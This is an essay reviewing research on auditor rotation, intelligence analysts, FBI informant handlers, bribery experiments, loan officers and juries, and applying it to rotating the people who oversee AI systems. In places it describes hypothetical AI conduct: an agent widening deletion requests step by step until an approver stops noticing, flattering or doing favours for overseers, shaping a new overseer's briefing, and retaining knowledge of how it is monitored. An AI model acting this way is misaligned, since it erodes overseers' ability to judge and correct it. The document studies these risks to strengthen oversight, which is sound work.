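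A lack of decline over five years does not show that the limit is unnecessary. Gipper and colleagues suggest that five years may be too short for complacency and capture to develop, or that other features of US auditing may prevent them. Nobody in the sample was allowed to stay for ten years, so the data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Biswas and colleagues reached a similar result with a much wider range of companies. Their working paper covers 25,756 sets of annual accounts from 3,192 Australian companies, including small companies and small audit firms, which the US data mostly leave out. After a mandatory change of partner, the quality of accruals in the second to fifth years was no different from that in the first year or the outgoing partner's final year. The researchers take this as a sign that the policy works, but the same result would also be expected if neither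 familiarity nor inexperience made much difference within five years. They measured quality only through accruals, so they could have missed a modest effect.

Evidence about longer service has to come from before the limits took effect. Lennox describes a study by Carey and Simnett (2006) of Australian companies when partners could still serve indefinitely. Partners who had been in place for more than seven years were less likely to warn that a distressed company might fail, and their clients were more likely to just beat profit targets. Both findings suggest that auditors had become too lenient. However, accruals did not show the same deterioration, which appeared mainly outside the six largest firms. In Taiwan, Chen, Lin and Lin (2008) found that accruals looked better the longer a partner had served. These relationships were voluntary, so a long-serving partner may have stayed because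 her client's accounts gave no trouble. The evidence gives some reason to think that leniency sets in after seven years, but it is a weak basis for a precise limit.

The clearest evidence in favour of partner rotation comes from China. Lennox, Wu and Zhang obtained government records of companies' profits before and after the audit, which let them see when an auditor had required a correction. The chance of a correction can be written as

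P(correction) = P(error in the draft accounts) × P(auditor catches and corrects it, if there is one)

The researchers argue that a scheduled change of partner should not affect the errors in the draft, so if corrections become more common around a rotation, the auditor must be catching more. They found more corrections in the departing partner's last year, which supports the embarrassment effect, and in the new partner's first year, which supports the fresh look.

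A weakness in their argument is that managers who expect a new partner might prepare the accounts more or less carefully. The Chinese setting also differs from many others because two partners sign each audit and only one of them rotated. The remaining partner could provide continuity while the new one took a fresh look. An organisation that staggered the terms of two people overseeing an AI system might get a similar combination.

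Other evidence suggests that auditors put in less effort at the end of a term. In the experiment reported in Winn's *Partner Rotation and PCAOB Inspections*, experienced auditors reduced their effort in the year before a mandatory rotation, but by less when they expected a high risk of inspection. An earlier version of the work by Gipper and colleagues also found that outgoing US partners spent fewer hours on a client in their last two years than in the previous three. Whether a departing auditor increases or reduces her effort may depend on whether she expects anyone to examine her work closely. Her successor could do this, but one who has spent a year shadowing her may be reluctant to expose her mistakes.

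### Changing the whole firm

Since 1975, Italy has required companies to change audit firms after nine years, and in 2006 it added a six-year limit on partners. This let Horton and colleagues estimate the effect of each kind of rotation while the other was in force. They studied 1,100 client-years from 227 companies between 2006 and 2012. The sample contained 150 mandatory changes of partner, 76 of them because the company had to change audit firms.

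A new audit partner was associated with better results on all three accounting measures. Unusual working-capital accruals were lower by 36% of their average, and the other two measures were lower by 26%. Changing the firm as well made no significant difference on two measures and was associated with a worse result on the third. Share prices followed profits more closely after a partner change, but a change of firm weakened this link.

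The simplest explanation is that the new partner brings the benefit and that losing the rest of the team cancels some of it. Horton and colleagues offer another. A partner who knows that a rival firm will eventually take over the audit has more reason to fear that errors will be found, and so does a colleague who takes over before then. In that case, partner rotation may have worked in Italy only because firms also had to rotate. The lack of a clear effect in the United States, where firms never have to rotate, fits this explanation, but many other differences between the two countries could also explain it. Horton and colleagues could not test their explanation because Italy never had partner rotation alone.

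Federsel's results seem to contradict theirs. He examined 6,103 firm-years from 1,542 non-financial companies in 29 European countries between 2018 and 2022. He looked at key audit matters rather than inferring audit quality from the accounts. Key audit matters are the issues that needed the most attention in an audit, such as the value of a struggling subsidiary, and the auditor must describe them in her public report. If a new auditor looks at a company differently, the list of issues should change.

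In years without rotation, 19% of the issues on the average list were new. The share was 22% after a change of partner and 37% after a change of firm. After allowing for differences such as company size, audit fees and industry, Federsel estimates that a new firm raised the share by 18 percentage points and a new partner by 3. Mandatory and voluntary changes gave similar results. He suggests that a firm's standard methods and remaining staff limit how much a new partner can change.

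The new list of issues is not necessarily better, because new firms dropped about as many old issues as they added new ones. After a change of firm, the average report contained 1.03 new issues and left out 1.12 from the year before, compared with 0.53 and 0.61 when there was no change of auditor. Some of the dropped issues had presumably been resolved, but a new firm could also drop an issue because it did not understand why its predecessor had worried about it. Some of the change may come from differences in how firms describe the same risk. Federsel's results therefore show that a new firm pays attention to different things, which is compatible with Horton and colleagues' finding that the accounts do not improve.

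Lennox describes a study of Brazil, South Korea and Italy by Harris and Whisenant (2012). In Brazil and South Korea, the quality of accounts improved after firm rotation became compulsory. But across the three countries, accounts were worse in the years just before and just after each forced change of firm than in the rest of the auditor's term. Harris and Whisenant concluded that the rule made auditors more independent, but that knowledge was lost with each change. If they are right, a term limit helps mostly by changing how people behave throughout the term, and the replacement itself is mainly harmful.

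That conclusion may depend on local rules. Lennox notes that Italy and South Korea also guaranteed auditors a three-year contract, so a client could not easily dismiss an auditor who annoyed it. Some of the benefit could have come from this protection. Spain provides even less evidence about the effects of replacing auditors, because its rule never forced a replacement. The government introduced a nine-year limit in 1988, counted every auditor's tenure from that year, and repealed the rule in 1995, two years before the first change was due. Ruiz-Barbadillo and colleagues found no difference in going-concern warnings before and after the repeal.

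### Failures in the first years

The most serious argument against rotation is that new auditors miss more. Carcello and Nagy (2004), in another study Lennox reviews, compared US companies that regulators had accused of fraudulent reporting with similar companies that had not been accused. Fraud was more likely during an audit firm's first three years with a client, but not significantly more likely after nine years. Johnson and colleagues (2002) found that accruals were of lower quality in the early years than in the middle ones, with no decline after nine years. Taken at face value, these findings suggest that rotation would replace established auditors with new ones who do worse audits.

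Comparisons of new and established audit clients are hard to take at face value because the two groups differ. A company that plans to mislead investors has a reason to replace an auditor who knows its business. If it changes auditors before committing the fraud, the fraud will fall in the new auditor's early years. The auditor's unfamiliarity with the company may have helped it hide the fraud, but these comparisons cannot show how much.

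Studies of forced changes partly avoid this objection, and their results are milder and less consistent:

- In Italy, Cameran and colleagues found somewhat weaker accounts in the first three years after a forced change of firm, even though the new auditors worked more hours in the first year.
- Corbella and colleagues, also studying Italy, found no effect when companies moved between the four largest firms and an improvement when they moved between smaller ones.
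- Kuang and colleagues examined 171 forced changes of partner in the United States and found limited evidence of more misstatements in the years just afterwards.

Biswas and colleagues found that audits of Australian companies were weak in the first year after a change of audit firm, but clearly better from the second year onwards. The first-year weakness was greater with smaller audit firms, smaller clients and less experienced partners. Australia does not force companies to change firms, so the objection about new clients applies here too. Still, the quick recovery suggests that much of the problem is that new auditors don't know the client well, which they can fix within a year or so. There was no first-year dip when only the partner changed, probably because the rest of the team already knew the client.

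In interviews that Daugherty and colleagues published in 2012, US audit partners described a slower process, saying they needed up to three years to understand a new client fully. Under a five-year limit, a partner who needed all three would have two years left to use that knowledge. *Auditor Tenure and Misreporting* (Cheynel and Zhou, 2024) estimates a model of competition between audit firms in which longer tenure lowers costs, improves audits and reduces misstatements, and forced rotation disrupts these gains. Its estimates concern changes of firm and depend on assumptions about how clients and auditors choose each other, so they do not settle whether rotating partners has the same effects.

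Replacing a whole team seems to do real harm in the first year or more, while replacing only its leader seems to do little. The fraud figures from the voluntary period probably exaggerate both effects.

### The auditor's starting attitude

Most of these studies compare average results, which may conceal opposite effects on different auditors. Bowlin, Hobson and Piercey (2015) tested this possibility in a laboratory in *The Effects of Auditor Rotation, Professional Skepticism, and Interactions with Managers*. Participants played managers and auditors, and some auditors stayed with the same manager while others rotated. The researchers also asked some auditors to assess how likely a manager's statements were to be honest, and others how likely they were to be dishonest. The second approach represents the professional scepticism that auditing standards encourage.

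Rotation improved audits when auditors started by considering honesty, but made them worse when they started by considering dishonesty. Among those who rotated, 64% of the sceptical group chose a low level of effort, compared with 53% of the less sceptical group, according to Accounting Today's *Study questions impact of audit firm rotation on auditor skepticism*. The researchers' explanation is that an auditor who deals repeatedly with one manager can find support for her initial suspicion or trust and acts on it, while one who keeps moving has little evidence for either and is less likely to act on it. Rotation therefore weakened both the trust that would have led to too little checking and the suspicion that would have led to more.

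These percentages call for some caution because they come from press coverage of the original article, to which the journal published a one-page correction in 2024. A laboratory game also leaves out the working papers and colleagues from which a real auditor would learn about a new client. But the mechanism still matters for combining rotation with training in scepticism. An employer might teach new approvers to assume that an AI agent's plan contains a mistake, then move them to another agent before they had seen any mistakes that would convince them of this. The researchers advise newly rotated auditors to look for evidence that managers' claims are false instead of trying to confirm them. An approver could do the same by looking first for the step in the agent's plan that is most likely to fail.

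### What carries over to AI oversight

A term limit reduces the future fees that a client can threaten to withhold from its auditor, and if Harris and Whisenant are right, this may account for much of the benefit of firm rotation. An AI system does not pay its overseer. An approver may still want to please her employer, for instance because her bonus depends on how many requests she clears, but her replacement would have the same incentive. An outside evaluator who hopes an AI developer will hire her again is much closer to the auditor's position, and a limit on repeat contracts could help in her case.

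Partner rotation is the better comparison for overseers inside an organisation. The firm keeps the client and its fees, so rotation mainly replaces the person who has become familiar with the client. The evidence for it is encouraging in Italy and China and mostly neutral in the United States and Australia. It also suggests that organisations can change the person in charge without much harm if the rest of the team stays. None of the studies found a dramatic improvement in the average audit, but they compared partners who could serve only five to seven years, and familiarity might do more harm over longer periods.

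Term lengths for auditors do not apply directly to AI overseers. An auditor reports on a company once a year, while an overseer who approves outputs may judge a hundred a day. If trust grows with the number of judgements, five years would be far too long a term for the overseer. A company's business also usually changes slowly, so what an auditor learns in her third year is still useful in her fifth. When a developer replaces a model, much of what an overseer knows about its weaknesses may become obsolete at once, so rotating her then would waste less knowledge.

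Federsel's findings suggest that replacing an overseer may do little if the working environment stays the same. A new approver who sits with the same colleagues, follows the same checklist and reads her predecessor's notes is likely to flag roughly the same things. To get a different view, an organisation might have to give the work to a separate team with its own methods, at least for a sample of cases. The new team might then drop some warnings that the first team had good reasons to give. The organisation could reduce that risk by asking the new team to explain each type of warning it dropped.

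The effects of rotation should also be easier to measure in AI oversight than in auditing. Researchers who study auditors rarely know how many errors the accounts contained to begin with, so they have argued for decades about accruals. An employer who plants errors in an AI system's output knows how many it planted. The conflicting evidence on auditors' final years is a good reason to run this test in overseers' last month too. The employer could also choose at random which overseers rotate, so that those who leave do not differ systematically from those who stay. With a few hundred overseers, such a trial might take only a year or two to answer some of the questions that remain open in auditing after half a century of rotation rules.

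## Moving analysts, informant handlers and loan officers between posts

Rotating audit partners brings in someone new to look at a company's accounts, ends the old partner's relationship with the managers, and lets the old partner know years ahead that a successor is coming. Studies of auditing rarely show which of these effects did any good. Research on intelligence analysts, police informants, bribery and bank lending is more helpful because each setting makes one of the effects easier to see. Separating them matters because an AI system could undo one effect and leave another intact.

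### Seeing the evidence afresh

Heuer (1999) observed in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* that an analyst covering a country for the first time sometimes notices what colleagues have overlooked for ten years. The book collects articles he wrote for CIA analysts between 1978 and 1986, applying the results of psychological experiments to their work. In the chapter *Perception*, he argues that people quickly form a picture of a situation from little evidence, then fit whatever they learn next into it. He calls this picture a mind-set and considers it necessary, since nobody could get through a day's reports without some expectation of what matters.

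One of his illustrations is a series of drawings in which a man gradually turns into a woman. People who see only a certain middle drawing are equally likely to see a man or a woman. People who start with the man and view the drawings in order keep seeing a man long after a fresh viewer would see a woman. Analysts similarly receive intelligence in small pieces, each of which fits their existing view well enough. When US agencies reviewed their work before the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973, they found that analysts had often compared the day's reports with the previous day's without examining the accumulated evidence as a whole.

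Heuer thought analysts were also handicapped by starting to watch a problem when the evidence is poorest. He drew on an experiment that the psychologists Jerome Bruner and Mary Potter published in 1964. They showed people colour slides of eight everyday subjects, such as a dog on grass, which started out of focus and slowly sharpened. They used three degrees of initial blur and three viewing times (13, 35 and 122 seconds), stopped before the picture was fully sharp, and asked people what they saw. The worse the initial blur, the less likely people were to recognise the final image, although it was equally sharp for everyone. According to Heuer, longer exposure to the blur also made recognition harder.

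Bruner and Potter thought that people hold on to a wrong guess until something plainly contradicts it. In *Object Recognition's Garden Path*, Rohrlich, Huang and colleagues (2020) suggest that the viewer also groups the parts of the image wrongly. In an older study they describe, viewers took the dark shadow under a black puppy for part of its body, and guessed that they were looking at a bull, a hog or a grand piano. As long as a viewer counts the shadow as part of the body, all her guesses will be wrong. In their own experiments, a blurred view lasting a tenth of a second delayed recognition, and the effect persisted across gaps of at least 105 seconds. They also cite work in which telling people after each attempt whether they were right did not significantly reduce the delay. If Rohrlich, Huang and colleagues are right about the cause, asking an overseer to keep an open mind may not help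 much, and someone who never saw the blurred version may do better.

The experiment's subjects looked at slides for seconds, whereas people may judge a government or an AI system for years, and Heuer wrote only that the experiment would have this implication if it generalised to analysts. But the mechanism does not require the thing observed to have any human qualities. A coding agent might ask in January to delete temporary files that it created, in March to delete files that look unused, and in June to delete files belonging to another team. An approver who has seen every step may find the June request only slightly unusual, while a newcomer would compare it with what she thinks an agent should do.

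An employer could test this with an experiment modeled on the one with the drawings. One group of overseers would review a series of outputs that gradually get worse, while another would review only the last batch. The employer would then compare how many faults each group found in that batch. If the groups did equally well, the case for bringing in fresh overseers would be much weaker.

The newcomer's advantage depends on what she sees first. If she starts on the day a new model arrives, she goes through the blurred stage like anyone else. If she starts later and reads her predecessor's summary first, she risks inheriting the system's influence on her predecessor. A briefing written by the AI system itself would be worse, because the system would then supply the first impression that she uses to judge everything else. She would do better to read a sample of the raw logs before the summary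 or the briefing. This is easier for an overseer than for an intelligence analyst, since the logs may contain nearly everything the system did.

An agency that moves its analysts between desks keeps getting fresh views but loses expertise. The usual complaint is that rotation produces generalists, who know a little about many countries and miss what a specialist would see. A newcomer may not know that an apparently routine change of ministers is extraordinary for that country. Similarly, an overseer new to a model may not know that it almost never apologises before making a mistake, and so may not wonder why it has just done so.

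Specialists have the opposite weakness. Heuer thought that those who know most about a subject have the most to unlearn when it changes fundamentally. Before German reunification, more generalist supervisors had to prod some specialists on Germany to accept how much was changing. A specialist's expectations are usually right and save her time, but nobody knows in advance when they will stop being right.

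In the German example, the specialists stayed in their posts and their supervisors supplied the fresh view. Heuer gives managers similar advice in *Perception*. They should have analysts spell out their assumptions, present competing views, and periodically re-examine important problems from the beginning. His list does not include rotation. An employer could follow this advice by keeping the approver who knows an AI agent well and having someone with no history with the agent review a sample of its work every few months. That would provide much of the fresh view at a fraction of the cost of rotation, although it would not reduce the approver's own attachment to the agent.

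### Breaking a relationship

Handling an informant is probably the closest human parallel to overseeing an AI system that is useful and possibly manipulative. An informant knows his handler well and may try to win her over, whereas a foreign government rarely knows the analyst who studies it. The handler needs the informant's information, but he may be a criminal with interests of his own, and the two learn about each other at every meeting.

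The best-known failure involves James "Whitey" Bulger, a Boston gangster, and John Connolly, his FBI handler. Bulger committed crimes including murder and racketeering while he was an FBI informant. He fled prosecution after Connolly tipped him off, though the authorities later arrested him. The case was a large part of why the Justice Department reviewed its rules on informants, according to the department's Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Management of its Confidential Human Source Validation Processes* (2019).

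The revised rules, from December 2006, set extra requirements for long-term informants, those registered with the FBI for more than five consecutive years. They made up nearly 20% of the FBI's informants in May 2019. The FBI must review each of them in more depth every five years. A committee of FBI and Justice Department officials must also approve the informant's continued use, unless the informant works on national security or foreign intelligence.

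The FBI's own policy also restricts how long an agent may handle the same long-term informant. The head of the field office must personally approve any handling beyond five years, and the agent needs approval again every five years after that. The head must have good cause, such as the agent's unique role in an investigation, the technical knowledge the informant's reports require, or a shortage of other agents with the right experience.

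The Inspector General asked to see these approvals, but the FBI's database could not produce a complete list. An official compiled a partial one by hand, covering 37 informants in 2018 who had worked with the same handler for at least five years. Eight of the files gave no reason for keeping the handler. The other 29 generally cited the informant's trust in the handler, their rapport, and the informant's productivity. The FBI supplied no evidence that anyone had ever refused an extension.

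The sample is small, and the Inspector General did not assess whether the reasons were valid. Still, the reasons are striking because the limit exists to interrupt close, comfortable relationships. Connolly could presumably have cited all three for Bulger. If an employer let AI overseers stay past their limit whenever they worked smoothly with the system, the overseers it most needed to move could stay most easily.

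Review by outsiders seems to have had more effect. Between February 2016 and November 2018, the committee reviewed 414 long-term informants. In about a third of the cases, it ended the FBI's use of the informant or attached conditions, questions or recommendations. One of the informants it told the FBI to drop was a child sex offender. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General takes the one-third figure as a sign that the reviews are worthwhile, which seems fair. The figure does not show that long service makes informants riskier, because the committee did not review a comparable group of newer ones.

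FBI officials disputed that an informant's length of service was a useful sign of risk, and in 2015 the FBI removed it from the scoring system it uses to decide which informants to check first. The Inspector General objected that past misconduct had involved long-term informants, and cited a 2017 investigation of an agent who had repeatedly entertained at least one such informant at home. Neither side had the figures to settle the matter. A long relationship gives misconduct more time to develop, but also gives the FBI more time to discover misconduct that started in the first year.

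The FBI also had too few people to enforce the limit. The number of headquarters staff who checked informants fell from 213 in 2010 to 29 in 2019, and by then nearly half of the long-term informants were waiting for a review. The reviews examined only one year of an informant's file in depth, and the guidance discouraged reviewers from drawing conclusions. Turnover among the senior officials responsible for the rules had left an updated manual unfinished, while the handlers in the sample stayed where they were.

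Rotation should be less disruptive when the handler oversees an AI system instead of a human informant. A human informant may refuse to talk to a stranger, so the FBI can lose valuable information by reassigning his agent. An AI system will normally work for whoever logs in, so trust and rapport no longer justify extending an overseer's time in the post. The need for technical knowledge still justifies some extensions.

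The benefit may be smaller too. Bulger would have had to win over a new agent from scratch and might have failed, whereas an AI model that has become good at pleasing people generally can use the same methods on each new overseer. If the system keeps its records, it will also retain anything the departing overseer told it about how her employer monitors it. Having more overseers also means more people who might reveal such information.

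### A laboratory test with bribes

The audit does not compare handlers who moved with handlers who stayed, so it cannot show whether breaking up relationships prevents misconduct. The economist Klaus Abbink made this kind of comparison in a laboratory, after the German government decided to rotate officials in posts vulnerable to corruption. He first described the experiment in *Staff Rotation* (1999) and published it in 2004 as *Staff rotation as an anti-corruption policy*.

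The participants, most of them students, each played either a firm or a public official for 30 rounds. In each round the firm could offer the official up to nine units of money, and the experimenter tripled any bribe she accepted. The official then decided honestly or corruptly. If the firm offered nothing and she decided honestly, both earned 36. If she accepted a bribe of six and decided corruptly, both earned 48, but each of the 16 other participants lost three. Accepting a bribe carried a 0.3% chance that both players would lose all their earnings.

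An official who had taken a bribe always earned six more by deciding honestly, so a firm had no reason to pay unless it trusted her to return the favour. When the same two people play every round, an official who cheats the firm can expect no more bribes, so she has a reason to keep her side of the bargain. Abbink removed this reason by giving each firm a randomly chosen official in every round. The average bribe fell by 44%, from 2.93 units to 1.65, and corrupt decisions fell by about two thirds. Firms still offered bribes in a third of the rounds.

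The results for fixed pairs came from an earlier experiment, so Abbink did not assign participants to the two versions at random. The comparison is still reasonably convincing because he used the same software and almost identical instructions. The participants playing officials changed partners every few minutes, far more often than any real organisation could manage.

Later experiments partly support this. *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany* (Bühren, 2020) found that officials in both countries returned bribes with favours less often when they dealt with strangers. *Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle* (Fisar, Krčál and colleagues, 2020) found that rotation reduced the share of bribes that officials accepted, but firms offered them just as often.

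Evidence from real workplaces is thin. U4's *The efficacy of geographic staff rotation in preventing corruption*, a review by an anti-corruption research centre, covers customs services, which use rotation widely. After Moldova moved 80% of the staff at one customs office in 2002, the administration reported that the office collected more revenue in a week than in the previous month. But this figure comes from the agency that ordered the move, and the officers may have behaved well only temporarily. In Serbia during the 1990s, corrupt networks adapted when officers moved to new border crossings. Rotation also failed in a customs division in Shenzhen, which had copied the bribery practices of other divisions.

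An AI system has no money to offer, but it can make an overseer's day easier by writing her reports, agreeing with her, or finishing work she would otherwise take home. She could start to return the favour by approving its requests less carefully, even if neither side planned an exchange. A new overseer would have no favours to return, so this part of the mechanism should carry over to AI oversight.

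The effect of rotation on the briber is more doubtful. Abbink's firms offered less because they could not predict how a stranger would react. An AI system would hold back for this reason only if it distinguished between overseers and considered the risk that one might report it. A system whose training has made it eager to please everyone would be as helpful to a new overseer as to the previous one. Like the firms studied by Fisar and colleagues, it would keep making offers, and any improvement would have to come from changes in the overseers' behavior.

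U4 also describes an economic model by Bayar in which rotation can increase corruption through intermediaries. This could happen in AI oversight if approvers changed every few months while a permanent team leader advised all of them on which warnings to ignore. Whoever wanted lenient approvals would only need to influence the team leader.

The World Customs Organization's guidance recommends that customs services assign inspections at random as well as rotate staff. An employer could similarly send each request from an AI agent to a randomly chosen member of a team of 20 approvers. No approver would deal with the same agent for long, and nobody would have to change posts. But random assignment would not reduce the total time each approver spends with AI systems, so it would not help with overtrust of AI systems in general or with loss of skill.

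### Expecting a successor

Loan officers at a multinational bank in Argentina had a reason to hide bad news even without bribes. Each officer recommended how much to lend to a company and also rated, every month, how likely it was to repay, so a poor rating could expose the officer's own poor judgement. In *Information and incentives inside the firm*, Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini (2010) found that officers became more candid when they expected someone else to take over.

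Their 2008 working paper covers 100 loan officers and 1,248 companies. The bank recommended that no officer keep a company for more than three years, but did not always enforce this. An officer who reached the 34th month with a company had a 58% chance of losing it within three months. Because the timing depended on when she had taken on the company, officers could predict a reassignment, and the researchers could separate its effect from changes in how the company was doing.

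The researchers judged ratings by whether the companies later defaulted, after allowing for the ratings that other banks gave the same companies. At the end of an officer's first year with a company, companies rated 2 were 20 percentage points more likely to default within a year than companies rated 1, the safest grade. By the end of the second year the difference had disappeared, so the distinction between the two grades no longer helped the bank predict default. By the end of the third year, when the officer was soon due to rotate, the difference was 28 points.

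Officers who ended up keeping their companies showed the same pattern before the three-year mark, so expecting a successor was enough to produce it. The bank also had a computer program that graded companies from their accounts and payment records. Its grades did not become more accurate in the third year, so it is unlikely that the companies had become easier to judge.

The officers' careers suggest why they behaved this way. An officer who downgraded a company in the third year went on to manage about 15% fewer companies. If she said nothing and her successor exposed the problem, the damage to her career was two to four times greater. The successor could report it in her first six months without harming her own career, since she had not made the loan. Rotation had no visible effect on the oldest quarter of officers, who presumably had less reason to worry about their reputations.

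Hertzberg and colleagues explain the choice with a model in which an officer wants the bank to think her skilled. A simplified version shows how it works. Suppose the bank starts with even odds that she is skilled. A skilled officer's borrowers stay healthy with probability *p* = 0.8 and an unskilled officer's with probability 0.2. When a borrower is in trouble, a skilled officer notices with probability *q* = 0.75 and an unskilled one with probability 0.25. If she reports trouble, the bank's estimate that she is skilled becomes

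(1 − *p*)*q* / [(1 − *p*)*q* + *p*(1 − *q*)] = 0.15 / 0.35 ≈ 43%

The table compares this with staying silent about trouble she has noticed, if the bank assumes that officers report whatever they notice.

| What happens | Bank's estimate that she is skilled |
| --- | --- |
| She reports the trouble | 43% |
| She stays silent and has no successor | 52% |
| She stays silent and her successor finds the trouble | 8% |
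| She stays silent and her successor finds nothing | 62% |

Without a successor, she does better to hide the problem than to report it. If a successor has an even chance of finding it, silence gives her 35% on average, so she does better to report it. The successor has to be reasonably competent, though. If the chance of discovery were only one in four, silence would give her 44%, and she would again have a slight reason to hide the problem.

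The data cannot show whether a limit of two or five years would have worked better than three, or what officers would have done with no limit. The result also depends on records that show who was responsible. In *Costs of Job Rotation*, Bhowal, Subramanian and Tantri (2020) studied another case of compulsory rotation among loan officers and found that it could hurt performance. If much of what an officer knows is impressions that nobody can verify, her managers cannot tell whether she or her successor is to blame for a loan that goes bad, so both officers may put in less effort.

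AI oversight should do fairly well on this point, because an approval system can record what the agent asked for, what the overseer saw, and how long she took to decide. But her sense that the agent has lately become evasive is harder to verify, and she may not write it down if she is about to leave.

The borrower corresponds to the AI system in this comparison, and the mechanism does not depend on the borrower's behavior. It should therefore work wherever an overseer has something to lose by reporting a fault. She may have recommended that her employer buy the system, or approved a series of actions she now regrets. If she knows that a competent successor will read the log in March, she has a good reason to report the fault in February. A contract rater who will never work for the employer again has much less reason to do so.

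Expecting a successor would do little to change the reports of an overseer who sincerely believes that the system is safe. The loan officers knew the bad news and chose whether to pass it on, but an overseer whose standards have slipped may not realise that she has any bad news to report. To detect this problem, her employer needs the successor's fresh view or errors planted to test whether she notices them.

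If overseers are hiding problems, the employer may not need to move many of them. It could tell them that a colleague will re-examine a random sample of their past approvals, and that they will be judged less harshly for problems they have already reported. The loan officers who kept their companies had also become more candid, so a credible chance of discovery might be enough. But the bank made the threat of reassignment credible by reassigning more than half of the companies that reached the limit, and overseers would probably stop worrying about a second review if they never saw one happen.

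## Jury service and other one-off oversight

The loan officers in Argentina could handle the same company for about three years, while a trial juror in the United States may hear a single case, vote on it and finish within a week. Few overseers have a shorter term. But courts also have several other rules to limit influence on jurors, and an employer who copied only the short term would miss much of the protection.

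### How courts protect a jury

The U.S. Code's *Title 28—Judiciary and Judicial Procedure* requires federal courts to select jurors at random from a fair cross section of the local community. This leaves a party little time to cultivate a juror in advance. Chastain's *The Effect of Jury Experience on Jury Verdicts* describes how bailiffs in one Arkansas district telephoned potential jurors the afternoon before a trial. The lawyers then questioned the 30 to 36 people who came and could reject some of them, so the final choice was not entirely random.

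During the trial, the parties can address jurors only in open court. Missouri Courts' *Step 3* tells jurors that lawyers will say little more than "good morning" to them, and that parties and witnesses must avoid them altogether. Illinois Courts tell jurors not to speak to any of these people or inspect the scene of an event on their own.

Jurors leave after the verdict, and the law limits how soon a court can call them back. According to the text published by Justia, federal courts cannot require anyone to attend as a trial juror for more than 30 days in any two-year period, except to finish a case. In the Arkansas district, people who had completed their service could not return for two years, which amounts to a cooling-off period.

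| Rule | Influence it limits | Does it depend on a short term? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random selection | A party picking a friendly overseer, or winning one over beforehand | No, a court could draw someone by lot for ten years |
| No private contact | Favours, friendship, and claims that the other side cannot answer | No, but people can keep to it more easily for a week than for years |
| A hearing for both sides | One-sided evidence | No |
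| Discharge after the case | Loyalty to people she would otherwise meet again, and habits from earlier cases | Yes |
| Limits on repeat service | The same loyalties and habits, built up over several terms | Yes |

A juror's short term mainly protects her from influence that depends on future dealings, since she gains nothing by pleasing a prosecutor she will never meet again. It does much less to protect her during the trial, when she depends on the rules about contact and evidence. If an AI developer hired a new evaluator every afternoon, chose her itself, and let the system brief her in private, her term would be shorter than a juror's, but the developer and its system would still have ample opportunity to influence her.

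### Longer service by lot

Federal courts select grand juries at random but drop some of the other rules. A grand jury's 23 members decide whether the evidence justifies charging someone with a crime, and they hear only the government's side, according to *Grand Jury*, from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana. That court usually keeps a grand jury for six months, but federal grand juries generally sit for 18, and a judge may add another six, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. In some smaller districts they meet for at most one to five days a month. At five days a month, jurors could spend 90 days with the same prosecutors over a normal 18-month term.

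A grand jury might agree with prosecutors too readily because it has worked with them for a long time or because nobody argues the other side. Shortening its term would address only the first cause. An approver who sees an AI agent's plan only through the agent's own description also hears just one side, starting on her first day, so rotating approvers would not solve that problem.

Classical Athens chose its council of 500 by lot and gave it a much broader job, which was to prepare the business of the citizens' assembly and supervise many public officials. Members served for a year, and nobody could serve more than twice in his life, so they had time to learn the work but could not make a career of it. The council constantly needed new people. Filling 500 seats for 30 years takes at least 7,500 different people if each may serve twice. A company with four approvers would need only 60 over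 the same period, but all of them would have to understand the AI agent they approved.

### Jurors who have served before

Short jury service has some value if serving changes how jurors judge later cases. Many trial lawyers believe prior service makes jurors more willing to convict. Dillehay and Nietzel (1985) tested this with the records of all 175 criminal trials that a county court in Kentucky held in 1973. Jurors there were on call for a month and then usually did not return for well over a year, so most of those with prior experience had sat on another jury only days or weeks earlier.

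Researchers compared the number of experienced jurors in each trial with the verdict, scored on a five-point scale where the top score meant conviction on the main charge. The correlation was 0.23, according to *Jury Decision Making*, a review of research on juries by Devine, Clayton and colleagues. Differences in the number of experienced jurors therefore accounted for roughly 5% of the variation in verdicts (0.23 squared is about 0.05). The evidence and the charges presumably mattered far more.

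The correlation is weak evidence that service changes people. Jurors gain experience over the month, so anything else that changes over the month, such as the order in which prosecutors bring their cases, could produce the same pattern. Lawyers also help decide who sits on a jury. Dillehay and Nietzel found no sign that jurors who convicted in their first trial served more often afterwards, which makes it less likely that selection favoured people prone to convict. But jurors whose first jury failed to agree served less often later, so the experienced group may have contained fewer stubborn people from the start.

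*Impact of Case Characteristics and Prior Jury Experience on Jury Verdicts* (Werner, Strube and colleagues, 1985) found that features of the case predicted verdicts better than jurors' experience did. The correlation between experience and verdicts was only 0.08 across 206 trials. With samples of this size, the gap between 0.08 and 0.23 could easily be due to chance. Pooling the two roughly gives about 0.15.

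Chastain found no significant relationship between jury experience and verdicts in 88 trials from 1978 and 1979, but his test had little power because it compared only the least and most experienced juries. The least experienced convicted in 34 of 44 trials (77%) and the most experienced in 13 of 15 (87%). The lawyers expected a difference in this direction, but it is weak evidence with only 15 trials in one group. A former prosecutor told Chastain that his office tried to open each court session with cases it was very unlikely to lose. If it succeeded, new jurors saw the strongest evidence, which would have partly hidden any hardening effect.

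Sentences provide somewhat better evidence of a change. *Effects of Prior Juror Experience on Jury Sentencing* (Himelein, Nietzel and Dillehay, 1991) had 101 people rate the severity of sentences from 143 trials and found that juries with more experienced members had given significantly harsher ones. The researchers suspect that jurors grew more sceptical of defendants' innocence and were affected by dealing repeatedly with the same judges and prosecutors, which would be a mild form of capture within a 30-day term. They did not test this explanation, and Chastain found no link between experience and sentences in Arkansas.

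Experienced jurors also learn things that the court would prefer them not to know. Chastain's examples are that a defendant who stays silent may well have a criminal record, and that prisoners in Arkansas served only a small part of their sentences. A juror who knows these things can tell the other eleven. Similarly, a person who oversees an AI system for long enough may learn to recognise the errors their employer plants, and tell colleagues how to spot them.

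### The effect of the previous case

Some of what looks like the effect of experience may be a much quicker effect of the previous verdict. Bindler and Hjalmarsson (2018), in *Path dependency in jury decision making*, studied more than 27,000 verdicts from London's Old Bailey between 1751 and 1808, when each jury heard an average of 42 trials in a row. Juries convicted 69% of defendants whose case followed a conviction and 59% of those whose case followed an acquittal.

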